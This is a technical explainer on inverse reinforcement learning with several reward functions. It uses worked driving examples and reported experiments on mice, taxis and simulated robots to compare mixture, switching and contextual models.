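# Inverse reinforcement learning with several reward functions: do models of context-dependent goals recover stable values?

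## Why might one reward function fail to describe a demonstrator?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward, a number that scores each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to use it to learn a skill from an expert's example and to find out which reward a natural system is optimising.

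Most IRL methods fit one reward function to everything the agent did. That is a strong assumption, because an agent's goals can change. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, take up the suggestion that fatigue, satiation and curiosity change an animal's goals over time. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, give the simpler example of a driver who wants to get to the store safely one day and is rushing to a meeting on another. Researchers have since built many methods that allow several rewards, but most of these return several rewards whether or not the agent has them.

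### The standard model

IRL describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and the actions the agent took in them. The analyst has the demonstrations and knows or estimates every part of the process except the reward function.

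A separate number for every state and action is often too much to fit, so many methods write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

Here φ lists measurable properties of the action, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns for a driver, and θ gives each one a weight. Finding the reward then means finding θ.

An action is worth its immediate reward plus whatever it leads to. The Q function adds the two:

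Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the value of being there, and E averages over the states the action might lead to. In the classic version V is the largest Q available at s′. Many recent methods use a smooth stand-in for the maximum, the logarithm of the sum of exp Q over the available actions.

Real agents do not always take the best action, and a model that gave mistakes a probability of zero would fail at the first one. The usual remedy is to treat the agent as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it picks better actions more often:

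π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

with the sum running over all the actions a′. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random; as the Boltzmann constant β grows, it takes the best action almost every time. There are two stories about where the randomness comes from, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that they lead to the same model. Econometricians suppose that each option carries a private random bonus, invisible to the analyst, and that the agent takes whichever option comes out on top. Machine-learning researchers suppose that the agent earns extra reward for keeping its choices varied. With matching scales the two stories produce the same Q function, the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, so no quantity of such data could tell them apart. So even the standard model allows for something hidden that sways the agent. But the private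 bonus is drawn afresh at every choice, whereas a context, the thing that selects which reward is in force, lasts for a while or comes back.

The last tool is the likelihood. The probability of a demonstration under a policy is the product of the probabilities of its actions, leaving out the transition probabilities because they do not depend on θ. IRL then searches for the θ that maximizes the sum of the log probabilities. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues do this by gradient ascent. They guess θ, compute Q and the policy, calculate the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, adjust θ to increase it, and repeat.

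The first illustration from Babeş-Vroman and colleagues is a five-by-five grid with puddles and a single path from start to goal that misses them. The best-fitting weights put the highest reward on the goal and a lower reward on puddles than on dry ground. But they point out that the path was one of many equally short ones, so the agent may have missed the puddles by luck. Maximum likelihood can therefore fit a preference to behavior that was due to chance. This does little harm with one path and three kinds of square, but it becomes more serious as a model gains rewards to fit.

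Another problem, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy, is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every behaviour optimal. They proposed choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead computes a probability distribution over rewards. Some ambiguity remains however much data is available, notably because potential shaping changes the reward without changing the agent's behaviour.

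A single reward function can still predict much of what demonstrators do. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) recorded 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for twelve weeks, over more than 100,000 miles, and fitted one set of weights on 22 road features to all of them. Their model gives each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. Only 53% of the trips matched the prediction over at least 90% of their length. The mismatches on the other trips might reflect noise, missing road features, or drivers who wanted different things on different days, and a single fitted reward cannot distinguish these explanations.

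### A driver with two kinds of trip

Suppose a driver repeatedly chooses between a fast road and a safe road. The roads soon rejoin, so the choice affects nothing afterwards, and the difference in their Q-values equals the difference in their rewards. The driver takes the fast road 90% of the time when late and 10% of the time with a child aboard. The two kinds of trip are equally common.

Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds. On late trips the fast road is ahead by ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20, and with a child aboard the gap is −2.20. (The gap means something only alongside the constant. At β = 0.5, the value Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used, the same choices would imply gaps of ±4.39.)

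If an analyst does not know the context of each trip and fits a pooled model with one reward for all the data, the fast road accounts for 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of choices. The best-fitting reward gap is therefore ln 1 = 0, which describes a driver who is indifferent between the roads and is wrong on every trip. The pooled model's loss, the average negative log-likelihood, is ln 2 = 0.693 per choice, while the loss with the contexts known is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325. Because log-likelihoods add across choices, this difference of 0.368 means that over a hundred choices the model with contexts typically makes the data about 10¹⁶ times more probable.

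The pooled reward also depends on how often each kind of trip occurs. If 80% of trips were late ones, the fast road's share would be 74% and the pooled gap 1.05, even though the driver's preferences on each kind of trip had not changed. A school holiday that changed the mix of trips would therefore look like a change in the driver's values. The driver's average reward gap would be 0.8 × 2.20 − 0.2 × 2.20 = 1.32, not 1.05.

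*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what a pooled fit computes in a related problem, where one utility function has to account for many pairwise comparisons, of the kind companies collect to train chatbots, and something that shaped people's answers is missing from the data. It proves that the fitted utility ranks options by Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to each of the others. Borda count depends on how often an option wins and hardly at all on how much is at stake. Suppose late trips still make up 80% of the driver's trips, but the safe road matters far more with a child aboard, with a gap of −10. The driver then almost never takes the fast road on those trips but still takes it on 72% of trips overall, so the pooled model favours it by 0.94. Averaged over all trips, however, the safe road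 is better by 0.24. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs and does not involve sequences of decisions, so it covers the junction but does not automatically extend to a long journey.

Limited experimental evidence shows that pooling demonstrations can hurt. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had a person drive a simulated highway in four styles, including one that avoided collisions but allowed leaving the road and one that hit every car. A learner that treated all the driving as one expert's work then did worse at serving a driver of a given style than a learner that first sorted the trajectories into groups. Because the person adopted the styles on purpose, the experiment measures how much pooling hurts performance when distinct rewards exist, not whether ordinary drivers have them.

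### Three places to put the context

A model with several rewards needs a rule for which one was in force when, and the methods divide mainly over that rule.

In a mixture model, also called a latent-class model, each whole demonstration comes from one of K rewards. The driver is either late or has the child aboard for the entire trip, and the data don't record which. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fit such a model by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden labels and refitting the rewards. Their method depends on repeated choices. If every trip had one junction, a model with two hidden contexts would predict the fast road on 50% of trips, as the pooled model does, so the data could not distinguish them. With two junctions per trip, the driver takes the fast road both times on 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41% of trips, whereas an indifferent driver would do so on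 25%.

A switching model lets the reward change within a demonstration, as when the driver drops the child at school and then hurries to work. Zhu and colleagues treat the sequence of rewards as a Markov chain, so the chance of a switch depends only on the current reward. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, object that such a chain has no memory for things that build up, such as fatigue or satiation, and replace it with a small neural network that takes in the history so far. Both groups test their models on ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth of 127 nodes, where a water port gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that has just drunk has good reason to leave the port it was heading for a minute earlier. A single reward on locations, however well fitted, has to average the goals of reaching the port and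 leaving it.

The remaining family treats the context as observed data. For example, the analyst knows whether a child was in the car and learns how the reward depends on it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, had already modelled human behaviour as a series of context-sensitive decisions and aimed to recover a "context-sensitive utility function". Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, describe each context by a vector c and learn a matrix W that turns it into feature weights, θ = cᵀW. They apply this to sepsis treatment, where a patient's age and weight affect what a good physician aims for. Because W gives feature weights for every possible c, the model also makes predictions for patients unlike any in the demonstrations, which a list of K separate rewards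 cannot do. However, someone must know in advance which facts matter and have recorded them.

### What a situational value would have to do

When the context is hidden, the analyst usually also has to set the number of reward functions, K. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that a fixed K assumes the analyst knows the true number of behavioural modes, which is often not the case. Zhu and colleagues see an advantage in letting researchers choose K, and with it how finely to divide an animal's intentions. Both positions are reasonable, but they are hard to reconcile. If the number of goals depends on the researcher's interests, it is unclear what it means to say that the mouse has three goals.

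Under a stricter definition, a situational value is a reward that belongs to a recognisable situation, recurs in new data and predicts behaviour there. For the driver, something other than the route choices, such as the child in the car, must identify the situation. A context described only as "trips on which the driver goes fast" does not explain why the driver goes fast. The preference must also recur the next month and improve predictions on trips not used to fit the model.

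Rewards that fail this standard are easy to produce. Suppose an indifferent driver tosses a fair coin at each of five junctions per trip, and an analyst sorts the trips into two piles, "fast" and "safe", by which road the driver took more often. In the "fast" pile the driver took the fast road 69% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.79, compared with −0.79 in the "safe" pile. The loss on the sorted trips falls from 0.693 to 0.621, and the analyst has two opposite preferences that both look plausible. But either one has an expected loss of 0.769 on the next coin toss, which is worse than assuming indifference. Published methods sort more carefully, weighting each trip by its probability under each reward, but they risk the same error when there are few trips and many rewards.

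Held-out likelihood, the probability a fitted model gives to data not used in fitting it, can expose a demonstrator who chooses by coin toss, but it could miss one who acts from habit. A driver might pick a road at random at the first junction and then mostly repeat that choice until the trip ends. Two reward functions would predict new trips better than one because early choices predict later ones, even though the driver doesn't care which road they take and the two rewards don't correspond to different situations. Information recorded separately from the choices, such as who was in the car or how long ago a mouse last drank, could help distinguish habit from context-dependent goals.

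## How are whole demonstrations sorted by the reward behind them?

Sorting the driver's trips into "fast" and "safe" piles puts each trip entirely in one pile, even when it could easily belong to the other. Expectation-maximisation (EM) instead gives each trip a probability of belonging to each pile. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues derived the EM algorithm for the mixture model.

Suppose there are N demonstrations and K rewards. Reward j has feature weights θⱼ and a share ρⱼ, the proportion of demonstrations that come from it. Write Pⱼ(ξᵢ) for the product of the probabilities that the Boltzmann policy for θⱼ gives to the actions in demonstration ξᵢ. The log-likelihood of the data is then

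Σᵢ log( Σⱼ ρⱼ Pⱼ(ξᵢ) )

If we knew which reward produced each demonstration, this would split into K separate IRL problems. Without those labels, the sum over j is inside the logarithm, so the best value of each θⱼ depends on all the others. EM handles this by alternating between two steps.

The E-step (for expectation) holds the rewards fixed and uses Bayes' rule to find zᵢⱼ, the probability that demonstration i came from reward j:

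zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ Pⱼ(ξᵢ) / Σₗ ρₗ Pₗ(ξᵢ)

The M-step (for maximisation) holds the zᵢⱼ fixed and maximises the log-likelihood that the data would have with labels, averaged over the possible labels:

Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ log ρⱼ + Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ log Pⱼ(ξᵢ)

The shares appear only in the left-hand sum and the reward weights only in the right-hand sum, so the algorithm can maximise the two sums separately. The best share is the average membership, ρⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ / N. The best θⱼ maximises Σᵢ zᵢⱼ log Pⱼ(ξᵢ), which is the ordinary IRL log-likelihood with demonstration i counted zᵢⱼ times. So the M-step amounts to running an existing IRL method K times on weighted data.

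### One round with the driver

Suppose a driver makes four trips of five junctions each, choosing the fast road five times on the first trip, four times on the second, once on the third and never on the fourth. The model has two reward functions (K = 2), each with a share of one half, and β = 1. The two starting guesses for the reward gap between the fast and safe roads are weak: +0.5 and −0.5.

The driver takes the fast road 62% of the time under the +0.5 guess and 38% under the −0.5 guess. A trip with f fast choices is therefore e^(0.5(2f − 5)) times as probable under the positive guess as under the negative one. This ratio is 12.2 for the trip with five fast choices, so the E-step assigns that trip a 92% probability of coming from the positive reward. The trips with four, one and zero fast choices get 82%, 18% and 8%.

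The M-step then refits the positive reward. The weighted number of fast choices is 5 × 0.92 + 4 × 0.82 + 1 × 0.18 = 8.07 out of a weighted total of 10, so the fast road's share is 81% and the new gap is ln(0.807/0.193) = 1.43. By symmetry, the other reward's gap moves to −1.43. The gaps reach ±2.15 after the second round and settle at ±2.19 after the third, close to the driver's true gaps of ±2.20.

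If both guesses had started at the same value, every trip would have had a 50% probability of coming from either reward. Both refits would then have returned the pooled gap of 0, and EM would have stopped there, with both guesses describing the same indifferent driver. EM guarantees only that no round makes the data less probable, so the starting point matters.

The driver's M-step only requires taking a logarithm. But when choices have later consequences, every gradient step has to recompute the Q function over the whole environment, for each of the K rewards, in every round.

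### The puddle grid and the highway

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a puddle grid with two simulated experts. They used five trajectories from Expert 1, who always went around the puddles on the way to the goal, and seven from Expert 2, who ignored them. They set K to 5 to allow for more clusters than experts. After one round, EM had correctly assigned a clear example of each expert's behaviour with high probability. It gave another of Expert 2's paths a 0.3 probability of belonging to Expert 1, which is reasonable, since someone who ignores puddles will sometimes avoid them by chance.

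The five clusters contained two distinct policies and three copies. The surplus clusters did no harm here, but the researchers had to compare the policies and identify the two experts by hand. Copies also divide an expert's share, so the fitted shares mean little until someone merges the copies. The test was also easy, because the experts were consistent and a reward could depend on only three kinds of square. As the coin-tossing driver in the previous section shows, a spare cluster can pick up noise instead of duplicating a real preference.

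In the highway experiment, one person imitated four driving styles in demonstrations that each lasted between ten seconds and two minutes. The researchers ran ten rounds of EM with K = 6. They then gave the learner a new drive in the "Student" style, which avoided collisions but allowed driving off the road, and scored the learner's behaviour by the Student reward.

They tried seven IRL and imitation methods inside the M-step, and the two that maximise likelihood earned the most reward. EM also beat a learner that ignored the earlier drives and learned only from the new one, so the old demonstrations helped once EM had sorted them. But the published scores cover only the Student style, and they measure driving performance rather than how well the six clusters matched the four styles.

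### Acting before the label is certain

To drive for someone, the learner has to turn K rewards into one policy while it is still unsure which reward applies. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compute the probability pⱼ of each reward given the new demonstration so far, then choose the policy with the highest expected reward. If f(s, a) is the (discounted) fraction of time a policy spends taking action a in state s, its value under reward j is Σ f(s, a) rⱼ(s, a), summed over states and actions. Its expected value is then

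Σ f(s, a) · Σⱼ pⱼ rⱼ(s, a)

The learner can average the rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and solve a single ordinary decision problem. This is sound decision theory as long as the rewards share a common scale.

Boltzmann IRL gives no such guarantee, because the data determine only the product of the reward and β. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis that grew out of the same work, describes the rule's advantage as linking variability in behaviour to the values of the actions. If β is the same in every context, the method therefore interprets erratic behaviour as weak preference.

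Suppose the driver cares exactly as much about taking the safe road with a child aboard as about taking the fast road when late. The child is distracting, though, so on school runs the driver remembers to take the safe road only 70% of the time. The fitted gap for school runs is −ln(0.7/0.3) = −0.85, against +2.20 for late trips. A car that thinks the two contexts equally likely averages these to +0.67 and takes the fast road. It takes the safe road only when it is more than 72% sure that a child is aboard. With the true, equal gaps the threshold would be 50%, so the driver's carelessness on school runs has reduced that context's influence on the car's choice.

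Using a separate β for each context would not fix this, because the data still determine only the product of β and the reward. The analyst needs outside evidence about how careful the person was, or a common unit for comparing the contexts. Potential shaping does not cause this problem, because the average of several shaping terms is itself a shaping term and so does not change the policy for the averaged reward.

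The highway experiment was a poor test of the averaging rule because the same person drove in every style and a long demonstration leaves little uncertainty to average over. Even for the distracted driver, five fast choices in a row make a late trip 243 times as likely as a school run, so the rule matters mostly at the start of a demonstration.

### Where EM starts

EM can settle on a poor solution if it starts badly, a common problem of which the driver with two identical guesses is an extreme case. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) chooses the starting point by grouping the demonstrations before any IRL. It adds up each trajectory's features, discounting later ones, and groups the totals with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of K centres. Each group then supplies an initial reward for EM.

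They tested this on randomly generated grids, each with three kinds of terrain and three experts who each preferred one kind. From 100 demonstrations, the warm start needed 3.4 rounds of EM on average, against 17.2 from random starts. More surprising is how little the likelihood revealed about the quality of the result:

| Method | Negative log-likelihood on new demonstrations | Clustering error | Reward error |
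| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm start | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| Random start | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| True labels supplied | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

Lower is better on every measure. The reward error is the value lost by acting on the learned rewards instead of the true ones, after pairing the two sets in the way that gives the lowest error. Random starts nearly doubled this error (the 95% intervals just overlap), but the resulting models predicted new demonstrations almost as well. Held-out likelihood can therefore be good even when the learned rewards are badly wrong, and with real data there are no true rewards to check against.

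Snoswell and colleagues also measure the quality of the warm start by proving a bound on how far the memberships zᵢⱼ would move in the next round of EM. The bound applies when the experts' typical trajectories are well separated in feature space and k-means puts most of them in the right group. It falls exponentially as the gap between groups widens, down to a floor set by the misplaced trajectories. Small movement means that EM has nearly converged to some local optimum, but the rewards there may still be far from the true ones.

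The separation did not appear on real data. The researchers applied the method to taxi journeys in Porto, on a road network of 292,604 segments. A separate clustering step set the number of rewards, K, to 3. Starting from the average features of each group gave a held-out score of 304.0, against 305.4 for random starts, and this difference was well within the error. Between 85% and 90% of the drivers shared a preference for higher speed limits, and the remaining rewards differed in the districts and road types they favoured. The reported scores only compare ways of fitting three rewards, so we cannot tell from them whether three rewards predict taxi drivers' behaviour better than one.

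### Same goal, different route

The other drawback of the original algorithm is that it has to plan repeatedly. *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) avoids this. If a policy is already optimal for a reward, no small adjustment to it can raise the expected return, so the gradient of the return is zero. With a linear reward, the gradient is a matrix multiplied by the reward weights, where the matrix describes how each feature total responds to each adjustment of the policy. The method estimates that matrix from the demonstrations alone and looks for weights that make the product zero.

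A matrix estimated from few trajectories is noisy, so usually no weights satisfy the equation exactly. The method therefore treats the estimate as a true matrix, for which exact weights exist, plus Gaussian noise. This gives a likelihood for each expert's data under each reward, which replaces the product of action probabilities in the E-step. With five demonstrations per expert, the method took 1.25 seconds on a puddle grid, compared with 61 seconds for the 2011 algorithm.

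The same grid shows why sorting by reward differs from sorting by behaviour. One expert ignored the puddles. Three others avoided them, one by going up first, one by going down first, and one by choosing between the two at random. All three routes were equally good for the same reward. Ramponi and colleagues found that their method grouped the experts more accurately than the 2011 algorithm did. Grouping also helped the method recover the right weights, which it could do from the "up" and "down" experts together but not from the "up" expert alone.

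The method sorts experts rather than individual trips, and gives each expert one reward. It assumes that the analyst knows who produced each trajectory and how many rewards there are. It therefore suits a group of people with different aims better than a single driver whose aims change. It also requires the reward weights to be non-negative and add up to one, which sets the scale of every reward by convention. This prevents a careless expert from losing influence when rewards are averaged, but it also means the weights can't express that one context matters more than another.

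In a trial on 14 Twitter accounts with K = 3, the method inferred what each group sought when it retweeted. The group that gave the most weight to popular posts consisted of a bot, a company and two human-resources managers. Account type was not part of the retweet data, so this pattern gives some independent support to the grouping. But the researchers noticed it only afterwards, and it rests on four accounts.

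### Grouping by behaviour first

These methods all need hand-chosen features. Later methods replace the linear reward with neural networks, and many build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a policy to produce behaviour that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from the demonstrations, and uses the discriminator's output as the reward. InfoGAIL, published in 2017, also gives the policy a latent code, a label drawn at random from K categories. Training favours behaviour from which the code can be inferred, so each code comes to represent a distinct way of behaving. Ess-InfoGAIL, from 2023, adds a small number of labelled demonstrations.

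Mone and colleagues object that such a model learns its groups and its rewards together, so a failure in one harms the other and is hard to trace. Their method, CoMI-IRL, first trains a network to turn each trajectory into a vector. Training brings the vectors for slightly perturbed versions and short segments of the same trajectory closer together, and moves the vectors for different trajectories apart. The method then links neighbouring vectors into a graph, finds clusters as its tightly connected parts without the analyst setting K, and runs ordinary single-reward IRL on each cluster.

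The researchers compared it with Ess-InfoGAIL on five simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations of each behaviour. Ess-InfoGAIL needs a value for K, so they ran it with K set to 3, 6 and 12. The scores below are adjusted Rand indices, where 1 is a perfect match with the true groups and 0 is no better than chance.

| Robot | True number | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 3 | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 6 | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 12 | CoMI-IRL |
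| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 6 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL did best on every robot when K was right. It lost a little when K was too small and much more when K was too large, though the index penalises splitting a group even when each piece is pure. The set-up also added to the larger loss, because the researchers mimicked too large a K by duplicating the labelled demonstrations, which encourages splitting. They mimicked too small a K by removing the labels for three of the six behaviours while leaving those demonstrations in the data.

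A wrong K harmed the rewards themselves less consistently. Mone and colleagues also ran k-means on the raw trajectories, applied the same reward learners that CoMI-IRL uses, and measured the distance between each learned reward and the true one. This distance runs from 0 to 1 and ignores scale and potential shaping. With K = 12, the k-means results were statistically indistinguishable from CoMI-IRL's on every robot but Reacher. Using too few clusters had mixed effects. On Pusher, going from six clusters to three raised the distance from 0.35 to 0.43 with one reward learner and lowered it from 0.50 to 0.43 with the other. A wrong K did more harm to policies. Ess-InfoGAIL's performance on Pusher collapsed whenever K was wrong, and policies trained on twelve k-means clusters did worse there than CoMI-IRL's.

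On Reacher, where an arm has to touch one of six targets, CoMI-IRL wrongly found 12 clusters, two for each target, because the elbow can bend either way. Mone and colleagues count this as a discovery about the data, and it is one for someone who wants to control how the arm moves. But the true reward depends only on how close the fingertip is to the target. The separate rewards for elbow-up and elbow-down were further from the true reward (0.71) than Ess-InfoGAIL's at K = 6 (0.62). Combining the rewards for each target reduced the distance to 0.54, but this requires knowing which clusters share a goal, and CoMI-IRL had separated them because it compares movements rather than goals. The number of clusters it finds can also depend on the order in which data arrive. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, it recovered the groups perfectly from all the data at once, but found too many clusters when the researchers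 held back one behaviour and added it later.

Comparing movements can cause errors other than splitting one goal into several strategies. If roadworks close the fast road one morning, a driver who is late for work has to take the safe one. Under EM, this forced choice has probability 1 under every reward, so it doesn't change the trip's cluster membership. A method that groups trips by resemblance may put the trip with the school runs or, if the record shows the roadworks, create a separate cluster for closures. The robot tests would rarely expose this mistake, because each demonstration came from a policy trained for one behaviour and nothing removed the robot's options partway through.

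## How can a model detect a change of reward within one demonstration?

A driver who drops a child at school and then hurries to work acts on two rewards in one demonstration. Suppose the trip has five junctions, and the driver takes the safe road at the first three and the fast road at the last two. A mixture model assigns one reward to the whole trip. If the driver usually takes the fast road 90% of the time when late and 10% of the time with a child aboard, the model gives 9 to 1 odds that the trip is a school run and counts the last two choices as mistakes.

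A switching model gives each step t its own context, zₜ. Without restrictions this would be useless, because the model could assign every choice to whichever reward favours it. Switching models therefore add a rule for how one context follows another, and they differ mainly in that rule.

### A hidden chain of contexts

The simplest rule for switching between contexts is a Markov chain, where Λᵢⱼ is the probability that context j follows context i. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Switched Markov Decision Processes* (Surana and Srivastava, 2014) uses such a chain to build complex behaviour out of simpler behaviours, each with its own decision process. Zhu and colleagues use the same kind of chain in hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL).

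EM now needs the probability of each context at each step. Listing every possible sequence of contexts is hopeless for long recordings, since 500 steps and three contexts allow 3⁵⁰⁰ of them. The forward-backward algorithm gets the same answer with two passes through the data. The forward pass computes αₜ(j), the probability of the choices up to step t together with context j at that step:

αₜ(j) = πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ) · Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(i) Λᵢⱼ

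The backward pass starts from βₙ = 1 at the last step, n, and computes βₜ(i), the probability of all the later choices if the context at step t is i:

βₜ(i) = Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ πⱼ(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) βₜ₊₁(j)

The probability of context i at step t, given the whole demonstration, is αₜ(i) βₜ(i) divided by the sum of the same product over all contexts. Here are the results for the school-then-work trip, if both contexts are equally likely at the start and each has a 95% chance of continuing at every junction:

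| Junction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road taken | safe | safe | safe | fast | fast |
| Probability of "late", from choices so far | 10% | 2% | 1% | 35% | 84% |
| Probability of "late", from the whole trip | 2% | 3% | 10% | 77% | 84% |

At the fourth junction the forward pass still favours the child, because switches are rare and one fast choice could be a slip. A second fast choice makes a slip less plausible, so the backward pass raises the probability of a switch by the fourth junction from 35% to 77%.

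The M-step is similar to the mixture model's. The new Λᵢⱼ is the expected number of transitions from context i to context j, divided by the expected number of steps in i that are followed by another step. The new reward for context i comes from ordinary IRL, with each step weighted by its probability of belonging to i.

HIQL is faster at that last part because it avoids the repeated planning of the original EM algorithm. It counts how often the agent took each action in each state and turns the counts into Q-value gaps (the log odds, as with the driver's two roads). It then subtracts the discounted value of what comes next and solves a small set of linear equations for the rewards in each state.

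Surana and Srivastava use a hierarchical Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of contexts, in a "sticky" form that gives extra probability to staying in the current one. Zhu and colleagues explain that the stickiness matters because earlier models with plain Dirichlet processes tended to create redundant contexts and switch rapidly between them. They also argue that sampling from such a model is too slow for even moderately large problems, so HIQL fixes the number of contexts, K, and initializes each context's probability of continuing at about 0.95, which EM then adjusts.

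### Switches that depend on the place

In HIQL the chance of a switch is the same outside the school as on the motorway. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) had already made this probability depend on the current context and the current state. Its example is a driver who plans to take the highway to lunch but changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect.

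One version of the model estimates a separate set of switching probabilities for every state the demonstrator visited, which takes a lot of data. The other predicts them from observed features of the state, such as traffic speed, using a logistic formula. It needs fewer parameters and also covers states that no demonstration reached. Nguyen and colleagues tested the second version on a five-by-five grid where the simulated expert sometimes gave up on reaching its destination after meeting a barrier. Even after they removed every demonstration that passed through one of the barrier squares, the fitted formula came very close to the expert's true switching probabilities there.

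Nguyen and colleagues also applied the model to 59 taxi trips in Singapore that shared an origin and a destination. One of the two fitted rewards favoured driving straight to the destination, and the other favoured a detour along particular roads. Drivers following the detour reward tended to stay with it at low speed and switch to the direct one at high speed. A model without switching found two versions of the direct reward and no detour. The evidence for switching is weaker than it looks, because in the trip shown in detail, the inferred switch happens as the driver turns from an uphill slip road onto a faster, flatter one. This makes a change of intention hard to separate from a change of road. The switching model's advantage over the model without switching also comes from a score averaged over all 59 trips, including those used for fitting, so it is not a held-out result.

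SWIRL, the model in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025), keeps the state-dependent switching, P(z′ | z, s), and also lets the reward in each context depend on the last L states instead of only the current one. In the mouse labyrinth, with L = 1, a reward on locations gives the water port the same value whether the mouse has just arrived or has been standing there. With L = 2, arriving can have a high reward and staying a low one, with no change of context. HIQL's switching assumptions are the special case where L = 1 and switching doesn't depend on the state, and the 2015 model is the case with L = 1 and state-dependent switching.

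To test the parts separately, Ke and colleagues simulated an agent on a five-by-five grid that alternated between a home reward and a water reward. It earned the water reward only for entering or leaving the water square, and it was more likely to change goals after reaching one. They generated 200 demonstrations of 500 steps each and fitted the models to 80% of them. All the switching models predicted the held-out steps better than a single reward did. The models with state-dependent switching labelled those steps accurately and consistently, and those without it did neither. Only the model with both state-dependent switching and L = 2 recovered the rewards accurately. The data came from that model, so the result shows how much accuracy a model loses by leaving out a dependence that exists, but not that real agents have it. On recordings of mice in an empty arena, L = 2 predicted held-out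 behaviour worse than L = 1.

Using history also takes a lot of computation. SWIRL treats each sequence of L states as one larger state, so a maze with 127 nodes has 127² = 16,129 augmented states at L = 2 and about 260 million at L = 4. Sheng and colleagues cite this growth as the reason to keep L small. The count overstates the difficulty somewhat, because a mouse with four moves at each node can produce at most 508 of the 16,129 pairs. Ke and colleagues fit L = 4 on the maze in two to three hours on a GPU. But even with more computing power, a fixed window can't cover fatigue that builds up over hundreds of steps.

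### A network that reads the history

PRISM, Sheng and colleagues' model, hands the history to a recurrent neural network, which reads the demonstration one step at a time and updates an internal summary as it goes. At step i the network receives an observation φᵢ and produces a weight f(φᵢ)ₖ for each context k. The weights add up to one. The probability that step i belongs to context k is then

wᵢₖ = f(φᵢ)ₖ πₖ(aᵢ | sᵢ) / Σⱼ f(φᵢ)ⱼ πⱼ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

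This is the mixture model's E-step applied to a single step, with the network's weight in place of the fixed share ρₖ.

In the M-step, PRISM refits each reward k with HIQL's closed-form method, weighting step i by wᵢₖ. It also trains the network to produce weights closer to wᵢₖ.

The network can learn rules that a Markov chain can't express, for example that the driver always changes goal after the third junction, or after the third traffic jam. But PRISM has no backward pass, so it never uses later choices to revise the probability of an earlier context. In the school-then-work trip, that revision raised the context probability at the fourth junction from 35% to 77%. Omitting the backward pass also saves little time on the mouse maze, where the E-step takes 0.03 of the 1.92 seconds in each round of EM.

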